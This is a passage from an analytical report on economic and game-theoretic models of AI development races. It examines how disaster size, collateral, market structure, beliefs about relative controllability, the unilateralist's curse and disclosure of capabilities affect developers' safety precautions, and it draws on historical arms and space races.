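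With a prize of 6, a state wants to lead only if π, its chance of control, is above 0.17. An accident that lowered π from 0.5 to 0.15 would therefore stop both states even under Tan's assumptions, but one that lowered it only to 0.2 would not. With a prize of 100, π would have to fall below 0.01, and it is hard to imagine a survivable accident that would convince a government its chance of control was that low. So Tan's pessimism about warning shots is right when the prize is very large and the rival is certain to go ahead, even if the accident changes beliefs about control.

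If the rival might wait, a warning shot can lead a state to wait too, even when it changes only *D*. Raising *D* from 10 to 100 lowers the trust the state needs in its rival from 25 to 2 per cent. A public disaster also brings the danger closer to common knowledge. Racing remains an equilibrium, but a pause becomes much easier to start.

As evidence for the model, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up AI development in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning about extinction. But governments would also have done this if they didn't believe the warnings, or if they believed them but had no reason to trust each other.

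### Changing what the leader stands to lose

If the shared disaster fails to deter because both states bear it equally, a penalty that falls on the leader alone should deter. Tan tests this by making the leader post collateral that it forfeits if control fails. The preemption threshold becomes

(*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/((1 − 2*S*)π),

where *K* is the collateral. In the example, collateral of 10 raises the threshold from 2 to 12, which closes the suicide region, and collateral of 20 raises it to the planner's 22.

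The collateral also makes a state's decision depend much more on its belief in control. With a prize of 6 and no collateral, a state deploys if it thinks its chance of control is above 17 per cent. Collateral of 20 raises that threshold to 81 per cent. An overconfident state could still deploy, so the scheme depends on states judging the danger accurately, or on somebody else judging it for them.

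In Tan's text, unlike in the equation, a leader who deploys without a safety certificate forfeits the collateral whether or not disaster follows. Because that forfeit is certain, it works like a higher *I*, and a forfeit of 10 instead of 20 would be enough to reach the planner's threshold. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, and expects the method to work best for disasters that people survive.

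Sharing the prize instead makes it less important to lead. If the follower receives a quarter of the prize, a state deploys only if it puts the chance of control above 33 per cent. If the follower receives 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. At a share of about 45 per cent, the suicide region in the example disappears. Both remedies work by separating the leader's prospects from the follower's, without changing the technology or the size of the disaster. This supports Tan's account of why the original race is so hard to deter.

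### Firms in a crowded market

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar result for companies in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. In their model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off when somebody achieves AGI, whereas in smaller markets they expect to benefit.

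Wioletta Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Firms may keep racing at an expected loss when there are many of them, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the winner gains 100 if doom is avoided, every firm loses 20 if it is not, and the chance of doom is 20 per cent. With *N* equal firms, each expects 80/*N* − 4 from the arrival of AGI. That is 12 with five firms but −0.8 with 25, because each firm's chance of winning shrinks while its loss from doom does not. A firm that dropped out of the field of 25 would expect −4 if the others carried on and the danger stayed the same, so it stays in.

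In this calculation, the break-even size depends on what the firms believe about control. It is 45 firms if they put the chance of doom at 10 per cent, 20 firms at 20 per cent, and between seven and eight at 40 per cent. When the firms think doom is more likely, there are more races that they would prefer nobody ran. But a higher estimate still gives no single firm a reason to leave, as long as that firm has some chance of winning a controlled system and pays nothing to take part.

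Market structure also affects how firms use their resources. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more firms, the firms shift resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Giving each firm more resources can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical market size. According to the Harris School, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms, even though it could reduce the risk in a larger market.

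Unlike Tan's rival, the competitors in this model respond to restraint. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, the others should slow down too, and all can end up better off. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. In Gan's model, by contrast, when a single laboratory adopts the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace, and the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that bound everyone.

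Competitors' responses could also explain why some executives call for regulation while investing billions. They may want rules that remove the pressure to keep up.

### More competitors or just two

Economists don't agree that a crowded race is the most dangerous kind. An earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, every developer releases a product, and the least restrained developer sets the risk for everybody. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a developer that holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. Equilibria with restraint can also exist, and in the best of them, two is the worst number of developers. With more rivals, taking a little more risk is less likely to turn a loss into a win, but dying in a catastrophe is just as bad.

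Suppose winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a developer's chance of winning depends on the cube of its product's strength. In Polborn's linear example, the risk of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is then 6.7 per cent with two developers and 6.1 per cent with three. For ten, Polborn's formula gives 2.6 per cent. But the formula ensures only that no developer can gain by slightly changing the risk it takes, and one of the ten could gain by roughly doubling its risk. If no developer can gain from a large change either, the figure rises to about 3.4 per cent, so risk still falls as the number of developers grows, but by less.

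In this example, the risk depends more on how decisive the contest is than on how many developers compete. If the chance of winning depends on the thirtieth power of strength instead of the cube, so that a small lead nearly always wins, the risk with two developers rises from 6.7 to 42 per cent. If the contest is decisive enough, every developer takes the maximum risk, however little each values winning.

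An additional firm divides the industry's resources further in the 2026 model, while in the 2025 model it makes taking extra risk less likely to benefit any one developer. A regulator who wants to use the number of firms as a safety measure would first need to know which effect is stronger in the AI industry.

### Separating belief from competition

Gan quantifies the role of competition. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 per cent. The difference comes from the contest for the prize and from the harm to others that each laboratory ignores. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, averaged over the two orders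 in which these forces can be removed. This share falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

Gan also considers what would happen if every laboratory published its findings at once. Nobody could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger of its own speed. In the model, the laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule. Their view of the danger hasn't changed, so in this case only competition was stopping them from acting on it.

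Gan doesn't measure how strong competition is, so the model doesn't show that competition matters more than belief. It assumes that laboratories put half their computing power into research, and sets the strength of competition at whatever would make them do so, given the danger. At that pace of research, a month's delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, which for small risks is close to the probability of catastrophe, by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for harm to others can explain why a laboratory would turn down a reduction of 0.0075, so competition has to account for the rest, about nine tenths of the 0.083.

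If the laboratories believed that racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the same month would be worth only about 0.017 to them, and competition would have to account for a little over half. At about 12 per cent, it would not have to account for anything. The same 18-month race could therefore come from laboratories that fear catastrophe but compete fiercely, or from laboratories that are confident of keeping control and hardly care who wins. Speed alone doesn't distinguish the two, so judging whether belief or market structure matters more requires separate evidence of how likely the people running the laboratories think they are to keep control.

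## Trusting one's own control more than a rival's

The belief "we could control it, they could not" compares developers, so a racer can hold it while being optimistic or pessimistic about the technology as a whole. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expressed a general doubt in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He thought that no laboratory, including his own, had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Somebody who doubts that anybody can control advanced AI may still think that some developers would do better than others.

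Trusting one's own control more than a rival's also differs from seeing the rival as an enemy. A government may expect its rival to control a system perfectly and use it for conquest, or to mean well but lose control of it. Only the second expectation is about controllability, although the two have similar effects on a race.

### A belief that works like hostility

A shared ceiling on control cancels out of the 2013 game because it multiplies the value of every team's victory equally. Suppose instead that a team gives itself a ceiling of *q*₁ and its rival a ceiling of *q*₂. This is again this report's own extension of the game. With the same symbols as before, the team's expected payoff is

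*p* × *q*₁*s* + (1 − *p*) × *q*₂*s*′(1 − *e*) = *q*₁ × [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*s*′(1 − *e*)*q*₂/*q*₁].

The *q*₁ outside the brackets has no effect on the team's choice. Inside them is the payoff from the original game, except that (1 − *e*)*q*₂/*q*₁ has replaced 1 − *e*. The team therefore behaves as if its enmity were

1 − (1 − *e*)*q*₂/*q*₁,

which we can call its effective enmity. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 1, enmity is 0.5, and each team thinks its rival's ceiling is half its own. Effective enmity is then 0.75, and precautions fall from 1 to 0.67. The beliefs are mirrored, so each team considers itself the safer one. If the true ceiling is 0.8 for both, these beliefs raise the risk of disaster from 20 to 47 per cent.

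The table shows the precautions of two teams with mirrored beliefs when μ is 1.

| Enmity, *e* | Rival's ceiling equal to own | Half of own | A quarter of own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Distrust of a rival's competence makes no difference when teams have the maximum enmity of 1. Such a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, so it doesn't care whether the rival would keep control. But teams with no enmity can start cutting precautions purely because each fears the other's mistakes.

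The effect of news about safety can therefore depend on whom it concerns. If an accident makes a team halve its estimate of everybody's ceiling, the team is as careful as before, but if it halves only its estimate of the rival's, it becomes less careful. A team can also become less careful when it lowers both estimates by the same number of percentage points. If it lowers its own ceiling from 0.8 to 0.6 and its rival's from 0.4 to 0.2, it now thinks itself three times as likely as its rival to keep control, up from twice. If both teams revise their beliefs this way, precautions in the example fall from 0.67 to 0.60.

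Distrust by one team is enough to lower both teams' precautions. If one team thinks its rival's ceiling is half its own, the other thinks the ceilings are equal, and each knows the other's view, the distrustful team chooses precautions of 0.82. Its rival lowers its precautions from 1 to 0.88 to keep up.

### The saviour premium

Tan adds the same kind of belief to the model in which two states decide who deploys first. The size of the disaster, *D*, no longer cancels once a state believes that its own chance of control, π_self, is higher than its rival's, π_rival. With a winner that takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

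π_self*V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival).

The last term is the "saviour premium", the value a state places on sparing the world its rival's attempt. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the new preemption threshold:

(*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival))/π_self.

Suppose *D* is 10, *I* is 1, and the state gives itself a 60 per cent chance of control and its rival 50 per cent. The premium is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which equals the cost of deploying. The smallest prize for which the state wants to go first therefore falls from 1.67 to 0.

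| Size of the disaster, *D* | Threshold if rival's chance is 50% | If it is 60% | If it is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 20 | −1.67 | 1.67 | 5.00 |

A state in the first column has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it leads and faces a 50 per cent chance if it follows. Each extra unit of damage makes following worse by 0.5 and leading worse by only 0.4, so the more damage the state expects from a disaster, the more it wants to lead. A negative threshold means the state would deploy a system that was worth nothing to it to keep its rival from deploying one. In the last column, where the state trusts its rival more than itself, expecting more damage makes it less willing to lead.

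A very small difference in trust can bring the threshold to zero. This happens when the gap between the two chances equals *I*/*D*, so if a disaster is a hundred times as costly as deployment, a gap of one percentage point is enough.

Like the rest of the model, this result assumes that the rival is certain to deploy. Suppose instead that both states can wait, as in the previous section, with a prize of 6 and a *D* of 10. A state that gives both sides a 60 per cent chance of control will wait only if it is at least 48 per cent sure that its rival will wait too. If each state still gives itself 60 per cent but gives its rival only 50, that threshold rises to 56 per cent. Raising *D* to 100 lowers the two thresholds to 3 and 14 per cent. Greater fear of disaster therefore still encourages restraint when the rival might wait, but less so in a state that trusts itself more than its rival. However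 large *D* is, such a state must be at least 11 per cent sure that its rival will wait, whereas without the gap in beliefs the threshold would approach zero as *D* grew.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

Tan presents the new threshold as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. The term comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016). They consider several people who could each take an action that would affect everybody. All of them want only the common good, but they judge independently whether the action would serve it. If it would do harm, the more people there are, the more likely at least one of them is to overestimate its value and go ahead.

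The unilateralist's curse is related to the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have overpaid, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In both cases the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high even if each is unbiased.

Suppose that a safe AI system would be worth 1 to the world and a disaster −4, so that deploying it is worthwhile only if the chance of controlling the system is above 80 per cent. The true chance is 70 per cent. Each laboratory makes its own estimate of that chance, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An estimate above 80 per cent is at least one standard deviation too high, which happens 16 per cent of the time.

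| Laboratories able to deploy | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |

No laboratory here is reckless or greedy, and their estimates are right on average. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to projects that any one participant can spoil. If a pause needed the agreement of all four laboratories, there would be an even chance of at least one refusing.

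The curse fits a race in some ways. One uncontrolled system could harm everybody, and nobody can undo its release. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even people trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. But rival laboratories read much of the same research and may use similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all ten laboratories in the table always made the same error, the chance of a deployment would be 16 per cent, the same as with one laboratory.

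A more basic difference is that Bostrom and colleagues assume the action has the same value whoever takes it, whereas the saviour premium exists only because a state thinks the value depends on who acts. A state can be pessimistic about its own system, judge both sides' chances correctly, and still deploy because it expects its rival to do worse. Tan's threshold is therefore not really a case of the curse, in which the harm comes from one actor's overestimate and all the others would have held back.

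Competition can also favour the most confident racer, who is likely to take fewer precautions and finish sooner, as the overconfident team did in the extended 2013 game. In Polborn's 2025 model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a level of risk can be an equilibrium, and all the others match that level. However, that player is reckless because it values the prize more, not because it is more confident. Additional competitors make everybody less reckless in this model, but under the unilateralist's curse they make a mistaken deployment more likely.

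### Allowing for one's own optimism

Bidders who know about the winner's curse correct for it by bidding less than their own estimate, and Bostrom and colleagues propose a similar correction for unilateral action. Under their proposal, a laboratory should ask what it would believe if it knew that every other laboratory had judged the system too dangerous. In their example, where the agents' prior uncertainty is as large as their errors, two agents should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above the break-even point, and four agents only if it is at least one standard deviation above. For four laboratories in the example above, this raises the estimate required for deployment from 80 to 90 per cent and lowers the chance of a mistaken deployment from 50 to 9 per cent.

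*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related argument against the view that the unilateralist's curse is a flaw in collective action that afflicts any group of agents. But the correction is harder to apply in a race. A rival that hasn't deployed may think the system is dangerous, or it may just not have finished building one, and its inaction is evidence of danger only in the first case. A laboratory that raises its threshold for deploying may also lose to one that doesn't.

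Laboratories need less self-knowledge if they decide by majority vote. In the example, five laboratories acting separately would have a 58 per cent chance of a mistaken deployment, compared with a 3 per cent chance that a majority would approve one. This again assumes that their errors are independent, and also that outvoted laboratories comply. Bostrom and colleagues raise another difficulty, which seems serious for AI. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those with the means leaves out many of the doubters.

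American microbiologists managed something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a general rule against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear such a rule would have done good in the past. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They suggest that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than its failures. The historical record is also a poor guide to actions that nobody would survive if they failed, because it can't include such a failure.

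### When the belief is true

Some developers probably are better at keeping control than others. Tan suggests that states might rationally invest different amounts in safety research, which would make their actual chances of control differ. If one state's research progresses at 10 per cent a year and the other's at 5 per cent, Tan's formula gives them a 63 and 39 per cent chance of control, respectively, after ten years. The first state could then deploy more safely than the second on the same date.

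The first state can lose this advantage by hurrying. If it deploys after five years to make sure of being first, its chance of control is also 39 per cent, because it learns twice as fast as its rival but for only half as long.

In the extended 2013 game, a safer team can sometimes reduce the total risk by racing harder. Suppose both teams take full precautions and are equally skilled, and μ is 1. If the safer team cuts its precautions slightly, it wins some races that its less safe rival would have won, but the races it would have won anyway become less safe. The cut lowers the total risk only if the safer team's ceiling is more than twice its rival's. Even then the benefit is small. With ceilings of 0.9 and 0.18, the best possible cut lowers the risk from 46 to 44.5 per cent.

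A lead that comes from skill or resources reduces risk much more than one gained by cutting precautions. With ceilings of 0.9 and 0.45, the risk is 32.5 per cent if both teams take full precautions and each wins half the time. If the safer team won 80 per cent of the time without cutting precautions, the risk would be 19 per cent. This is the strongest argument for wanting a careful developer to lead, but it supports helping that developer more than it supports the developer rushing.

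Joining a race to make it safer is harder to justify in this game because a third team makes the others less careful. Suppose two teams have ceilings of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, and a third enters with a ceiling of 0.9. If the teams ignore the difference in ceilings, precautions fall from 1 to 0.67 and the risk rises from 50 to 58 per cent. Whenever entry lowers precautions by a third, an equally skilled newcomer reduces the risk only if its ceiling is more than two and a half times that of the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is more favourable to entry and finds that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. The 2013 game also leaves out the possibility that a newcomer might persuade its rivals to adopt better methods. Tan cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

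### When both sides believe it

Two rivals can't each be safer than the other. The harm comes mostly from their disagreement about which one is safer, as the example with ceilings of 0.9 and 0.45 and an enmity of 0.5 shows.

| What the teams believe | Precautions of the safer team | Precautions of the other | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceilings are equal | 1 | 1 | 32.5% |
| Both know which team is safer | 0.90 | 1 | 33.5% |
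| Each thinks its own ceiling is twice the other's | 0.67 | 0.67 | 55% |

In the second row, the less safe team has no reason to race. It values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own but considers it twice as likely as its own, so its effective enmity is zero. In the third row, the safer team's belief is exactly right, but the risk is still much higher because its rival believes the same about itself.

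Better evidence about both sides' safety work could move the teams from the third row to the second. Bostrom and colleagues cite Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they started with the same beliefs and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates. Real governments don't start with the same beliefs, and they may not believe what a rival says about its own estimates. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, which would take away the evidence that might settle the disagreement.

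The physicist Joseph Rotblat acted on a similar comparison, though his was about intentions and progress rather than control. In 1939 he realised that a uranium chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project, according to Bostrom et al. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated how likely the United States was to use the bomb offensively, both errors that favoured building it, and he left the Manhattan Project.

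### Adding the belief to recent models

Many recent race models do not allow for this disagreement. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions, incomplete information and asymmetric payoffs as possible extensions of their model. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers the popular argument that it would be worse if "they" built the system, but it gives both sides the same probability of keeping control. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future work should let states differ in how bad they think losing control would be, which is a separate belief from how likely each side is to lose it.

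*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) does include private information, but about intentions. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage over another, and only the first state knows whether it would use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The paper analyses four kinds of costly signal that the first state could use to show restraint, including tying its own hands and incurring a cost in advance. A convincing signal would lower enmity, but it would not reassure a rival that expected the first state to lose control of its AI despite good intentions. In the extended 2013 game, that worry matters most when enmity is low.

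We can add the missing belief to the model of Roussel and colleagues, keeping their equal states, a winner's advantage of 1 and an 82 per cent chance of victory for a lone racer. If a state puts the danger of racing at 15 per cent for both itself and its rival, it will pause alone only if a disaster is more than 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it keeps its own danger at 15 per cent but puts its rival's at 20 per cent, that threshold rises to 21 times. If it puts the rival's danger above about 24 per cent, it will not pause alone however bad a disaster would be, because pausing would make the side it considers more dangerous likely to win.

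The threshold for keeping to a mutual pause stays at 1.6, because a state deciding whether to break the pause considers only the danger of its own racing. A state that trusts itself more than its rival may therefore never be willing to stop alone, however much it fears a disaster, but still have good reason to keep an agreement under which both stop.

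## What teams gain or lose by knowing each other's capabilities

In the 2013 game, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues call this result "the curse of too much information".

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, teams know only that capabilities lie between 0 and μ. With private information, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With public information, all teams know each other's capabilities. They give real examples of the last two. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons capability private by running the programme in closed cities that were missing from most maps. The American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 made each side's capability public.

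### Knowing only one's own capability

A team with private information can adjust its precautions to its strength. Suppose two teams use the same rule *s*(*x*) to choose precautions for a capability of *x*. If the more capable team always scores higher, a team with capability *x* wins whenever its rival's capability is below *x*, which happens with probability *x*/μ.

We can again look at a tiny cut in precautions, ε. The cut lets the team overtake a rival whose score is up to ε higher. Scores rise with capability at a rate of 1 − *s*′(*x*), where *s*′(*x*) is the rate at which precautions rise, so the chance of meeting such a rival is ε/[μ(1 − *s*′(*x*))]. Winning instead of losing to that rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability *x*/μ, and then the cut costs it ε. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

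*se* = *x*(1 − *s*′(*x*)), and therefore *s*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *e*),

up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses precautions of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8.

A weak team will probably lose the race, so it risks little by being careless. A strong team would like to be careful, but it has to allow for rivals that are taking fewer precautions.

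### Knowing everybody's capability

When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on Δ, its lead over the next team. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for that team to overtake it.

If the leader is ahead by Δ and takes precautions *s*, the laggard has to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − Δ to win, so its victory would be worth about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard. The laggard therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses precautions of Δ/*e*, or full precautions if its lead is at least *e*. When the enmity *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses precautions of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

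The table gives the average risk for two teams, from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Enmity, *e* | Weight of capability, μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Having no information is safest in every row of the table, but a team that has spent years building AI systems can't avoid knowing something about its own capability. In practice, teams and governments can choose only whether to keep capabilities private or reveal them, and which of these is safer varies from row to row.

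### When disclosure makes the leader more careful

Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2 and the leader's capability is 1.9. If capabilities are private, the leader chooses precautions of 0.95 whatever its rival's capability, so the risk is 5 per cent. If capabilities are public and the rival's is 0.5, the leader can take full precautions without losing its lead, and the risk is zero. If capabilities are public and the rival's is 1.8, the leader's precautions fall to 0.1 and the risk is 90 per cent.

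Comparing the two rules shows that making capabilities public makes the leader more careful if its rival's capability is less than 1/(1 + *e*) of its own, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, unless the leader would have taken full precautions anyway. The rival has to be less than half as capable as the leader at an enmity of 1, and less than two thirds as capable at 0.5. Disclosure therefore makes the leader more careful in a larger share of races when the teams are less hostile.

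Disclosure becomes less attractive as capability matters more (a higher μ). With private information, a winner is careless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. For two teams, the chance of this is inversely proportional to the square of μ. With public information, the leader is careless whenever one rival is close behind, and the chance of that falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to μ. At an enmity of 1 and a μ of 10, the risk is about 1 per cent with private information and 10 per cent with public information. At an enmity of 0.5, disclosure is safer up to a μ of about 1.67 and more dangerous above it.

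Adding teams usually raises the risk, but private information can also reverse this effect. When enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is about 1.3 per cent with five teams and 3 per cent with two, because a larger field is less likely to contain only weak teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

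### When luck can decide the race

In their 2023 article for the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Emery-Xu and colleagues model luck with a logistic contest between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its precautions, state 1 wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where the plain e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6 and 99 per cent when it is 50.

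Decisiveness should be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an old one. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example of the luck involved. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons in a reactor, but Soviet scientists had already made the same discovery and failed to apply it to their nuclear programme.

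Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. Luck weakens the second effect. Consider two states that know they are equally capable. A small cut in precautions, ε, raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, which is worth *m*ε/4 × *se*. The cut costs it ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when

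*s* = 2/(*em*).

At an enmity of 0.9, equally matched states choose precautions of 0.22 when *m* is 10 and 0.44 when it is 5. They take full precautions when *m* is below about 2.2. In the 2013 game, where luck plays no part, the same states would take none.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' calculations for an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, private information is riskier than public information when *m* is below about 6, and less risky above that. The order switches because, as *m* falls and luck matters more, states grow careful more quickly when information is public. With public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where even a little luck makes it much less certain that a small cut in precautions will win. With private information, most of the danger comes from weak states, which usually face a rival well ahead of them, so a little luck barely changes their chances.

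At these values, however, the advantage of secrecy disappears as *m* grows without limit. The model then approaches the 2013 game, whose formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are private or public. But with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the gap between 33 and 42 per cent remains in the limit. The value of 6 therefore applies only to one pair of parameters, and a government can't use it to decide when to stop publishing.

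Emery-Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, with no information or private information, risk rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero, and that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information. With an enmity of 0.9, a μ of 1.44 and an *m* of 6, their formula gives a risk of only about 5 per cent when neither state knows its own capability.

They recommend revealing capabilities early in a technology's development, while progress is uncertain, and keeping them private in the final stages. They also warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can itself be harmful, because a state that believes decisiveness is high will cut its precautions even if luck will decide the race.

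The Forum summary applies the model to AI. Leading laboratories regularly published their results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which Emery-Xu and colleagues say contradicts the 2013 predictions. They attribute this to uncertainty about how to build advanced AI. But laboratories would also be more careful if enmity between them were low or if they believed carelessness was very dangerous, so the observation doesn't show that uncertainty was the reason.

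### When the loser's precautions count too

In the 2013 game, only the winner can cause a disaster. In a real race, the loser may also run dangerous tests before anyone wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore set the chance of avoiding disaster to γ times the winner's precautions plus (1 − γ) times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1.

Each state then bears less of the cost of its own carelessness. If it wins, its rival's precautions protect it too, and if it loses, it has less at stake. With no information, precautions in the original equilibrium are multiplied by

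γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*).

For two states with an enmity of 1, a μ of 1 and no luck, making both sides' precautions count equally lowers those precautions from 0.5 to 0.25 and raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent. At an enmity of 0.8, precautions fall from 0.625 to 0.375, which is a proportionally smaller drop because a state that places some value on its rival's safe victory has a reason to be careful even if it loses.

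When capabilities are private, this reason matters most to weak states, because they expect to lose. If enmity is low enough, the weakest states can become the most careful. Moderately strong states are then the most dangerous, and they are also more likely to win than the weakest. In the simulations with public information, at an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, risk also rises as the loser's precautions count for more.

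Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions more than nitrogen oxides. They attribute the difference to each country keeping more of the benefit of its own sulphur cuts. For technology races where losers can cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest paying more attention to highly capable states, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader.

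### Four races from history

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four cases, sorted by what the states knew and how far behind the laggard was, or thought it was.

| Case | Capabilities | Gap to a capable leader | Risk taken by the laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | Private | Large | High |
| South African nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |
| Sputnik and the space race | Public | Small | High |
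| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own rather than give up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

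One problem with that explanation is that the United States was not behind. In the model, a state with private information knows its own capability and the range of its rival's, and it is never wrong about either. But the missile race depended on a false estimate, which an honest disclosure would have corrected by showing that the Soviet Union was behind. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the same history, is mainly about this kind of mistake. It argues that Americans who urged a sprint to build the atomic bomb, and later to close the "missile gap", were wrong about how far their rivals had got.

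When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned, correctly, that its rival was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but after the launch he put speed first. An American test failed that December, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. This fits the prediction that states race harder when they learn they are close. However, the satellite race involved the same two countries as the missile race and began in the same month, so it is hard to attribute American haste to secrecy in one case and openness in the other.

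South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious and stopped supplying nuclear fuel, but South Africa's rivals did not start programmes of their own, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to secrecy. The case is a weak example of a close race, though, because no comparable rival was trying to finish first.

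Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. Argentina and Brazil have the technical ability to build a bomb but have not done so, while North Korea, whose enmity is higher, has built one. But states also get civilian nuclear technology under the treaty and risk retaliation if they build weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention both incentives but leave them out of the model.

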